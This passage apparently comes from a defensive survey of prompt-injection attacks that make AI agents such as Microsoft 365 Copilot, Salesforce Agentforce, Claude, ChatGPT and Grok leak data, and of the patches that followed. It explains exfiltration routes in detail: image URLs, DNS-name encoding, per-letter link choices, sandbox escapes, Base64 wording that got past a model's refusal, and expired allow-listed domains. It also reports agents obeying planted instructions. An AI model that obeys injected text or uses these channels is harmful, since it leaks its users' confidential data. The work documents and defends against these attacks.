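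The flaw received two different scores on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) traces the difference to the click, which only Microsoft counted as something the victim had to do. For flaws like this one, CVSS adds a number for the damage to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds up:

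- if the victim has to act: 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which becomes 6.5
- if the victim does nothing: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which becomes 7.5

SearchLeak did need a click, so Microsoft's score is the more accurate one. Despite that score of 6.5, Microsoft labelled the flaw "Critical" in its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft also reported that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it had already fully mitigated it.

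EchoLeak's severity scores conflict as well. Aim Security told SC Media that the score was 9.3, but Intruder's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists 7.5. SearchLeak got the same score from the National Vulnerability Database, although EchoLeak needed no click. The scores are therefore a poor way to compare these attacks. They also don't affect what customers have to do, since Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers.

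### ReLeak: three more exits

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Each begins as EchoLeak did, with an email that sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

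In another attack that used an image, Copilot put confidential information into the image's address, the employee's browser requested the image through Bing, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the request to the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), notes that the attack resembles SearchLeak, which had needed a click.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. The injected instructions made it save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers opened the link during the background processing they do on new OneDrive and SharePoint files. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat window or setting a strict Content Security Policy on Copilot's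 page would not have stopped the leak, because the request never went through the employee's browser.

The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short Python programs for jobs such as calculations. These programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox. Cato's researchers got around this restriction and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. Unlike a classifier, which can miss a cleverly worded email, a network block should work whatever the program tries to do. A company could reasonably have relied on it even if it expected the model to sometimes follow an injection.

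Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal gives the date of each fix, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the same three dates, citing the security news site BleepingComputer.

| Exit | CVE number | Fixed in 2026 | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in the code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6, raised from 7.4 |
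| Link in a saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | None confirmed by 3 December |
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | None confirmed by 3 December |

Microsoft therefore fixed the sandbox flaw, which it rated as critical, within about four to seven weeks of the report. The other two flaws stayed open for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Two of the three CVE entries were still empty placeholders when Faisal wrote about them, so the public record added little to Cato's own description. Customers again did not have to do anything to get the fixes.

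Companies can also add the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov reports no confirmation that the sandbox flaw affected those agents.

Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published its findings. This is weaker evidence that no attacks happened than it would be for break-ins on a company's own network, because in the Bing and saved-file attacks the data left from Microsoft's servers, where the victim's security staff would have had little chance of seeing it.

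Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing a group of AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, and an automated system can try far more wordings than a person can, which matters because success depended heavily on wording in Rahman and Kim's tests.

### Patches and what they leave open

Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three parts of ReLeak, and each fix reached every customer at once. Still, Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from that conclusion, but the history of the Bing exit supports it.

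Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. SearchLeak then used Bing to get data out, and Microsoft declared that flaw fully mitigated on 4 June 2026. Eight to eleven weeks later, Cato reported another leak through Bing, this time without a click, so attackers could still get data out that way after two rounds of repairs to Copilot. The June fix may have blocked only one way of making Bing fetch an outside address, or it may have fixed an earlier step of SearchLeak and left the route through Bing open.

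New features have also given attackers more ways to get data out. In early 2025, Aim Labs had to get it out through Copilot's answer. By the summer of 2026, Copilot could also save files and run programs, and Cato found a way to leak data through each. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published in August, describes how the security firm Rubrik also escaped the sandbox. Its attack began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send Copilot further instructions, read its replies and decide what to ask for next. This attack relies less on luck than EchoLeak, in which the attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context when the email entered it.

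Varonis found two more leaks that started with a malicious link. Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, and The Next Web reports that Microsoft took from August 2025 to January 2026 to patch it. CoSnitch, described in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, also planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its servers as well.

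Microsoft's defences for Copilot come in layers, which work well when they fail independently. For EchoLeak, Aim Labs studied the layers one at a time and built a single email that passed them all, and link removal and image removal failed for the same reason. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate how many attacks get through is therefore too optimistic. For example, if four layers each stopped 90% of attacks, that calculation would predict that only one attack in 10,000 gets through.

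EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack all depended on an approved domain whose servers would fetch an outside address. All three would have failed if Copilot's page could load images only from servers that never do this, whatever address the model had written. Reddy and Gujral also recommend a stricter policy. This restriction would prevent Copilot from displaying many of the pictures that come from Bing or SharePoint. It would not have stopped the leaks through saved files or the sandbox, which didn't involve the browser.

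A company could also keep outside email out of the context whenever Copilot works with internal documents. This would stop an email attack even if Copilot still had ways to send data out. Ravia writes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's patches have since reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. But without outside email, Copilot couldn't check a customer's complaint against the terms of the contract, which is the kind of work that companies buy it for. The restriction also wouldn't keep out hostile text that an employee had already saved as an internal document, such as the CV in the second Notion attack.

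Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model never to obey anything between them. Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags give reason to doubt that this would be enough, especially against an email that, as in EchoLeak, sounds like an ordinary request between colleagues.

Their proposal for access control based on provenance looks stronger. Ordinary software records where each piece of text came from and uses that record to decide what the model may do. Once an outside email is in the context, for example, the software could refuse to let internal data into any web address, saved file or program, without having to recognise the email as malicious. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, works on a similar principle. But such software has to cover every way data can leave, including features that nobody has thought of as exits. Before ReLeak,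 few administrators would have expected a saved Word file to send data out by itself.

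## Salesforce Agentforce: web forms and customer records

An email from outside carries its sender's address, which software can use to track where the text came from. Text in a customer relationship management (CRM) system often loses that sign of its origin. Companies use CRM systems to keep track of customers, possible customers and sales. Salesforce is a major maker of CRM software, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that search the records and draft replies to customers.

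Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets strangers add customer records through a form on a company's public website. A visitor enters a name, an employer and an enquiry, and Salesforce stores the answers as a "lead", its term for a possible customer. Days or weeks later, a salesperson asks the agent about that lead. The agent fetches it with the same tool it uses for other records, so the visitor's words enter the context as the contents of an internal record. Even if a field labels the lead as coming from a web form, the model can still follow instructions in the visitor's text. Telling the agent to trust only internal records would not solve this, because the form's text is stored in one.

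Attackers can also use support requests to plant instructions in customer records. Zenity Labs describes doing this through Web-to-Case and Email-to-Case, which turn messages from the public into support records. The target was Salesforce's Einstein assistant. To prevent prompt injection, Einstein was designed not to read what its tools returned. The researchers got around this with instructions that Einstein followed when the user asked a related follow-up question, and they used the method to make it corrupt records. Two later attacks on Agentforce, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, made the agent leak records.

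### ForcedLeak: an expired domain for five dollars

The security firm Noma Security reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) lists its CVSS score as 9.4 and reports that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Nytro (2025) reposted Noma's full report on a security forum under the title *ForcedLeak*.

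Noma's researchers first looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The name, company and email fields held only 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field held 42,000. The text they finally used was about 400 characters long, so a limit of 1,000 characters would not have blocked it and might have cut off some real enquiries.

They then wrote a request that an employee might make, asking the agent to check a lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The injected text was a numbered list that looked like such questions. The first two were harmless, and one of them asked what colour red and yellow make. The third asked for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last item asked for an image at the end of the reply, with those email addresses in the image's URL. When the reply appeared, the employee's browser requested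 the image and sent the data out, as in the Copilot attacks.

The employee's request made the attack easier, because it told the agent to do much of what was written in the record. Noma gives no success rate, so it is unclear how well the same text would have worked if the employee had only asked for a summary of the lead. The researchers took the agent's answer to the colour question as a sign that its boundaries were too loose. Stricter limits on the agent's subjects would probably not have prevented the leak, since the damaging question was about sales leads, which the agent was meant to handle.

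Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the image. It allowed images from 22 domains or groups of domains, most of which belonged to Salesforce or its workplace chat service, Slack. One of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Noma registered it for $5 and pointed it at a server that logged every request. The browser applied the policy correctly, but the policy allowed the domain by name, regardless of who owned it.

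The list also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage and log the requests it receives. An attacker may therefore not have needed the expired domain.

### What Trusted URLs enforces

Salesforce took back control of the expired domain. According to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the company first audited and corrected the Content Security Policy, then added a second check called Trusted URLs. Salesforce began enforcing this check on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products.

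Trusted URLs is an allow-list for the agent's answers. Before an answer appears in the Salesforce web application, software checks the web addresses in it against the list. It replaces any address that is not on the list with a redaction marker, as PromptArmor explains. The Content Security Policy acts later, when the browser is about to load something. Unlike a policy on images, Trusted URLs also covers ordinary links, so employees can't click on links to addresses that are not on the list.

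TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must list each outside domain their agents need, or the service may be disrupted. This makes it tempting to approve whole domains. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the instructions for a newer product, uses docs.google.com as its example of an address to add. Willison describes an attack on another company's email assistant, Superhuman, that got data out through the same domain. Google Forms runs on it, and a form can store data that arrives in a web address, so an attacker only had to create a form and read the entries. No one has shown this attack working against Agentforce.

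Salesforce Ben quotes a Salesforce spokesperson as saying that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". The patches did no more than this, so a stranger could still fill in the form, and the agent could still follow what the stranger had written.

In April 2026, the firm Capsule Security published an attack that needed no web address. According to Claw Times, which draws on reports in VentureBeat and CSO Online, text in a public lead form made an Agentforce agent collect information about leads and send it out by email. Capsule found no limit on the amount of data the attack could extract. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and that agents now need a person's confirmation by default before they take actions by email. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database,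 describes the flaw as exploited in practice. That seems to misread Capsule's demonstration, as Claw Times mentions no real attack.

### SalesBleed: getting past the check

Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. Like ForcedLeak, it began with instructions in a Web-to-Lead form that took effect when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM") that the record stayed in the database afterwards, so every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work.

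In Zenity's test environment, the agent could read accounts (records of the companies a business deals with) as well as leads, according to 三村 (2026) in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* ("The 'SalesBleed' vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce"). The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity's report, quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, adds that an attacker could have used the instructions to request any data the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes contacts.

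Zenity had to bypass Trusted URLs to get the data out. Antipov writes that the check mishandled certain domain endings (the last part of a name, such as ".com") and certain sequences of special characters. Software like this has to find the addresses in a text before it can compare them with the allow-list. If it misses an address that a browser would recognize, that address stays in the answer even if it isn't on the allow-list. The agent could then put customer data into an image's address, and the browser would request the image automatically. In some cases Agentforce displayed a message that security rules had blocked the content when the data had already left, so the employee would have had no reason to report a leak.

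A second way to leak the data used Slack's link previews. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically fetches the page to generate the preview. If the agent posted a link to the attacker's server with customer data in the address, Slack's request delivered the data without anyone clicking. The Content Security Policy on Salesforce's own pages did not apply, because Slack made the request.

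The remaining weakness was in a standard Agentforce action for replying in Slack conversations, which did not require the employee's approval or make clear who had started it. Someone outside the company could use a web form to make the agent post a phishing message, such as a link to a fake login page, in an internal channel. Employees might well trust a message from their own company's agent more than an email from a stranger. A stolen password could then give the attacker access to far more data than the agent's search tool could reach.

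### How a domain-name lookup carries data out

Poireault writes that SalesBleed used "DNS-based exfiltration". DNS, the domain name system, translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. Before a browser can load anything from shop.example.com, it has to get the address for that name from a resolver, a server that the company or its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it queries other servers, working from the end of the name to the beginning. The first directs it to a server for names ending in ".com", which directs it to the name server for example.com. That name server receives the full name and replies with the address.

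Whoever owns a domain can choose its name server and log every name that arrives there. An attacker who owns attacker.example could use this as follows:

1. The injected instructions make the agent write an image address that begins with the stolen data, such as northwind-250000.attacker.example for a customer called Northwind and a deal worth $250,000.
2. The browser asks the resolver for the number behind that name.
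3. The resolver has never seen the name, so it passes it on to the attacker's name server.
4. The attacker reads the customer and the amount in the server's log.

The attacker's server doesn't have to reply, because the lookup already contains the data. Each dot-separated part of a domain name can have up to 63 characters, and the whole name about 253. An encoding that uses 32 different characters stores five bits in each character, so a single part holds 63 × 5 ÷ 8, or about 39 bytes. That is enough for a company name and a deal size, and the attacker can spread a longer list over many lookups.

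Antipov describes the leak as an image request to the attacker's server and doesn't mention lookups. The two accounts are compatible, because a browser has to look up a server's name before requesting an image from it. The leaked data could have been in the server's name, the rest of the address, or both.

A check on links can prevent such a lookup only if it recognises the address and removes it before any software acts on it. A firewall that refuses all traffic to the attacker's server would stop the image request, but by then the company's own resolver would have passed the name along. Some programs also save time by looking up names before anyone has asked to open the page. A check on the agent's answers also doesn't detect lookups by other software, such as a program that the agent runs to analyse a file.

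A company can instead set its resolver to look up only approved names. This protects every program that uses the resolver, but not an employee whose computer uses a different resolver at home, or a service like Slack that does its own lookups.

### What each fix covered

Accounts of the SalesBleed repairs give different dates. Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August 2026, while Antipov writes that Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. Both dates could be right if Zenity tested the fix a day later. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who was behind them. By 21 September, it had confirmed that the whole chain no longer worked and that risky actions in Slack needed the user's approval by default. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, writes that all three flaws were patched by mid-August, but this probably leaves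 out the approval step. By the more detailed timeline, the bypass stayed open for 11 weeks after the report, and the last repair took 16 weeks. 三村 found no CVE number for SalesBleed and no public evidence of real attacks.

The 2025 fixes stopped attackers from using the expired domain and kept ordinary addresses on unlisted domains off the employee's screen. SalesBleed got around the address check with addresses it failed to recognise, while Capsule's attack used email, where the check didn't apply. The 2026 repairs corrected the check and put a person between the agent and Slack. None of the reported fixes makes an agent treat web form text differently from the rest of a record.

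A company could reasonably start by blocking the routes by which data can leave, since Willison considers them generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. But it has to block all of them, and at Salesforce they included images, email, Slack previews and possibly domain names.

Companies can also limit what the agent can read, just as the manufacturer could remove the budget ceilings from the purchasing agent's file. An agent that answers new enquiries rarely needs the whole table of accounts, and ordinary software can show a salesperson whether a lead's employer is already a customer.

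Restoring the record of where text came from is harder. Salesforce could label form fields as outside text when it stores them, so that software could apply provenance checks like those in the research systems CaMeL and FIDES. But the label would have to stay with the text when someone copies it. When a salesperson pastes part of an enquiry into the notes on an account, the stranger's words end up in a field that only employees fill in. Leads that arrived before the labels existed would have none, and one of them could already contain instructions. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, but a list of polite questions like the one in its demonstration would be easy to miss.

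## Limits on where an agent may send data: Claude, ChatGPT and others

An injection that completely takes over an agent's work still leaks nothing if the agent cannot contact the attacker. Ordinary software can enforce limits on where an agent sends data without judging whether a text is malicious. Salesforce's Trusted URLs applies such a limit to the agent's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit which web addresses their agents may open, and both companies tightened their rules after researchers got around them.

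### Claude's web fetch rule

In September 2025, Anthropic gave developers a tool called web fetch, which lets its model Claude read web pages. The tool's software refuses any address that isn't already in the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, an address must come from the user or from the results of an earlier search or fetch. Willison tried the Claude app and found the same limit.

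This blocks the usual leak. In the purchasing example, the hidden paragraph told the agent to open an address on the supplier's site with the budget figures added to the end. That address doesn't exist until the model writes it, so the software would refuse to open it, however persuasive the paragraph was. Scrambling the figures wouldn't help the attacker, because the software only checks whether the address has appeared before.

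However, the rule let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that this was enough to leak data. Willison (2026) explains the attack in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Paul's website told AI assistants that they had to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical list of profiles. Each letter linked to a page with another set of letters. Claude followed the links that spelled out the user's name, and Paul's server recorded every request. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, all of which Claude remembered from earlier chats. The server showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice.

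Claude's choice of links carried the data, although Claude had not composed any of the addresses. As dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, the tool could only read pages, but requesting a page also reveals to the server which page the reader wants.

Each time an agent chooses one of k links, it can leak up to log<sub>2</sub> k bits, so n choices can leak up to n × log<sub>2</sub> k bits. A twelve-character name made of letters and a space contains at most 12 × log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 57 bits. Leaking the name takes twelve requests if each page offers 27 links, but only six if each page offers 1,000. Anthropic's documentation suggests capping the number of requests as one precaution. A cap makes the leak smaller, but five choices among 1,000 links would still leak about 50 bits, enough for ten letters.

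Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping Claude from opening links it finds on fetched pages. It paid Paul no reward, saying that its staff had already found the flaw. The fix makes browsing less useful. For example, a purchasing agent could read a supplier's home page but couldn't open the delivery page unless a search returned that page or the buyer supplied its address.

Developers can also reopen the gap by accident. Many programs built on Claude paste outside text, such as an incoming email, into the user's message. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the software then treats any address in the email as if the user had typed it. An attacker could put a full set of letter links in the email, and Claude would be allowed to open them.

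### Approved destinations that pass data to the attacker

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs programs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose network settings block almost all outside domains. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published a way to get files out of it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who gives the agent a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file found online that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. Instructions hidden in the file in tiny white text make Claude upload the largest document it can find to Anthropic's own file service. That document is a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers.

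The network settings allowed this because Anthropic's domain was on the approved list. But anyone can open an account there, and the hidden text supplied the attacker's API key, which identifies the account a request belongs to, so the document went to the attacker's account. Claude never asked for approval. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and in another test used the same file service to make the larger Opus 4.5 leak customer records.

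In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, had already shown the same route for sending data out in Claude's chat product. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report, then said on 30 October that closing it had been a mistake. After the Cowork demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

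In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described an attack on ordinary Claude chat that again used the file service. The attack began when the victim clicked a link, so the instructions did not come from retrieved text. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that, five months after Rehberger's post, Anthropic had fixed the injection but was still working on the other flaws. Checking the domain can't prevent this, because the user's uploads and the attacker's go to the same domain. The software would also have to check the account, for example by refusing any key except the user's own.

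Superhuman's email assistant had a similar weakness. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which the malicious instructions arrive in an email that the user never has to open. When the user asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant copies other emails into the address of an image, which the browser then requests. Superhuman's Content Security Policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, so the request submitted the emails to the attacker's form. One answer leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

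Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address to answer a question, so attackers could use it to send data out without relying on Google or images. The browser's policy had no effect on these requests.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the affected features the following Monday and released patches on 9 and 18 December. It made further repairs on 11 January 2026, six days after PromptArmor reported more problems. These repairs were much faster than most of those in the Copilot and Salesforce cases, and switching the features off first kept users from being exposed while the company worked on a fix.

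In April 2026, PromptArmor found the same Google Forms exit in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after an update had extended the product to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI has fixed it. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* explains a 2023 attack on Google's Bard chatbot that used script.google.com, where outsiders can run small programs of their own. Odder still, the default list of approved domains in Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service that people use specifically to record incoming requests.

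Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, chats and files, leaked data through the user's own inbox. Microsoft's documentation says the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts a Teams message, but the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user. This exception was unsafe because the messages could contain images from outside websites, which the user's software requested when the user opened a message.

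PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, hid the instructions in five of the 81 lines of a file that, as in the Claude Cowork attack, was supposed to teach the agent a task. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for recent documents and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. Anyone with such a link can download the document without logging in, so the attacker needed only a short address to obtain a whole file. Limiting the length of requests would therefore have done little to reduce the loss.

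The attack worked in all five trials, and PromptArmor confirmed that it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, then among the strongest models. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about once in 20 tries. But they show that a new and capable model did not reliably prevent the attack.

PromptArmor treated this as a risk in the product's design and reported no fix. It advised administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops the agent from creating the links. Employees can then view those files only in a browser and can't download, print or sync them. Even with downloads blocked, an image address in a message could still leak text that the agent has read.

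A month later, PromptArmor reported a separate flaw in Copilot Cowork's sandbox. A program inside the sandbox could not reach the internet directly, but it could have a file-copying service outside fetch any address. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that this let an attacker send commands in and receive the results, even after the user had pressed the stop button. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it had mitigated the flaw, shortly before it repaired the sandbox exit that Cato had found for ReLeak.

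### ChatGPT and the leak from OpenAI's servers

In two of the ReLeak attacks, the data left from Microsoft's servers, so the victim's company had little chance of seeing it leave. Radware's *ShadowLeak* had already described a similar leak from ChatGPT in 2025. Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and asked for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails, sent by the attacker, looked like a message about a company restructuring and told the agent to look up the employee's name and address on what it called a compliance site.

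The agent opened the attacker's web address with the personal data in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the firewall and browser settings at the user's company could not block it. OpenAI already checked the addresses of images shown in ChatGPT's answers, but Radware found no comparable check on addresses the agent opened by itself.

The model treated Radware's first, open requests as malicious, and later it opened the attacker's address but left out the personal data. The researchers then told it to encode the data in Base64 to keep the data secure. Radware reports that this version worked every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of the email that Radware published and gives a success rate of 50% in testing. Neither company says how many trials it ran, and Radware had several versions of the email, so the two figures may describe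 different versions.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from changing an address before opening it. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around that rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, with instructions to spell out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order. The researchers also numbered the addresses by position to keep the characters in the right order. Each position needs 36 addresses, 26 for the letters and ten for the digits, so a text of up to b characters requires 36 × b addresses.

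OpenAI fixed this on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link was in a public index or met another exception. About seven months later, Paul's attack on Claude relied on the same weakness. Rehberger had already described the idea of using one address per letter in 2023.

### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains how the company's current check works. It first gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many trusted sites have redirects, links that immediately forward the visitor to another site. A short list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

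OpenAI instead runs a crawler, a program that browses the public web and records the addresses it finds, with no access to anyone's chats. When an agent wants to open a page or load an image, the software checks the crawler's index for the exact address. If it is there, somebody published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's data. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

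Like Anthropic's rule, this check doesn't depend on recognising a secret. In ShadowLeak, Base64 encoding got personal data past ChatGPT's defences, and a simple cipher defeated the outgoing-data filter that Rahman and Kim tested. Putting an encoded secret in a web address would still make the address new, so the check would stop it.

This check can interrupt users. If a page is too new or obscure for the crawler to have found, or exists only for one customer, such as an order status page, the user sees a warning or the agent looks elsewhere. After a warning, the user has to decide whether an unfamiliar address is safe, which is difficult if it contains a long string of letters and digits. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the check covers page visits in its Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in Deep Research.

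Addresses that the crawler has already indexed can still leak data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. An attacker could assign each letter and digit to one of 36 indexed pages on a blog, or assign whole words to pages on a site with thousands of them.

The dishonest supplier could do this with its product catalogue. Suppose its site has 1,000 indexed product pages and the budget ceiling is below $10,000. The hidden paragraph could instruct the agent to divide the ceiling by ten and open the product page with that number. If the agent requested page 473, the supplier would learn that the ceiling is about $4,730. The link check would allow the request because the agent is opening a single public page that has existed for years.

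Rehberger suggests that the software should refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or keep a copy of each page and reuse it. Either change would disrupt a scheme with one page per letter, since most names repeat a letter. But Radware's numbered addresses never repeat, because each character has a different address at each position. An attacker with enough indexed pages could use the same method, though a 20-character text would require 720 pages instead of 36. Neither change would affect the supplier, who needs only one request.

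So the link check makes large leaks slow but leaves small ones possible. Whether that is acceptable depends on the secret. Someone would probably notice a 50-page contract leaking one character at a time, but a price, a password or the name of a takeover target is short enough that it could leak unnoticed.

Rehberger also warns that OpenAI's own developers may forget to apply the check to every product, as had happened before. OpenAI introduced its first check on image addresses in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone didn't have it.

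### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts in June. The setting is off by default, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists what it changes:

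| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be missing or out of date |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers and can't fetch them from the web; uploading and generating them still works |
| Files | ChatGPT can analyse files the user uploads but can't download any |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | The user can't give them network access |
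| Connected apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

The change to browsing closes the gap left by the link check. When ChatGPT reads a stored copy, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so the supplier can't tell that the agent chose page 473. ShadowLeak would also have failed, because it needed both Deep Research and a live request.

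In this mode, the user gives up much of what makes ChatGPT an agent in return for protection. The purchasing agent could not do its job well, since delivery times change and a stored copy of a page might be months old. Users can turn the mode off in a single chat for such a task, but this removes the protection just when the agent starts to read live outside pages.

Connected apps are the main remaining risk for companies. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an agent make changes in any app where an outsider might see the result. For example, a comment on a shared document could expose data to everyone with access to the document. OpenAI also says that injected text in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, and that new techniques might extract data despite the restrictions.

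xAI's chatbot Grok had an exit that stayed open for much longer than Superhuman's. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how a web page could steal a user's chat data when the user asked Grok for nothing more than a summary of the page. The security firm disguised the instructions so that filters could not read them. But the leak also required Grok to send the data to an outside address, and nothing stopped it from doing so. Adversa reported the problem to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August, the day before it published. A limit on destinations could have blocked the theft even though the filters had failed.

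### What a destination rule has to cover

A list of approved domains checks only the first place a request goes. The model can put data in any other part of the address it controls, so a sound rule has to approve complete addresses. Even then, the model can leak information through its choice of approved addresses. The most it can leak this way, in bits, is the number of requests times log<sub>2</sub> of the number of addresses available for each one. A company can reduce both numbers, but the leak is zero only if the agent has no choice at all or the attacker can't see what it chooses.

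If anyone can open an account on a service, the rule also has to check whose account receives the data. Anthropic's file service and Google Forms are both legitimate destinations, but the attacker was a customer too. An attacker can also have an account on cloud storage, shared document or code-hosting sites. If the software can't distinguish between customers' accounts, the rule has to treat the whole service as public.

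Other software may then send the data further. The Teams server did this in EchoLeak, the file-copying service did it in Copilot Cowork, and a mail program does it whenever it loads an outside image. Messaging apps do it when they fetch link previews. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this by default when people use it through Telegram. A rule on the agent's own requests can't prevent any of this, so the operator also has to remove outside images and links from everything the agent writes, including messages to its user.

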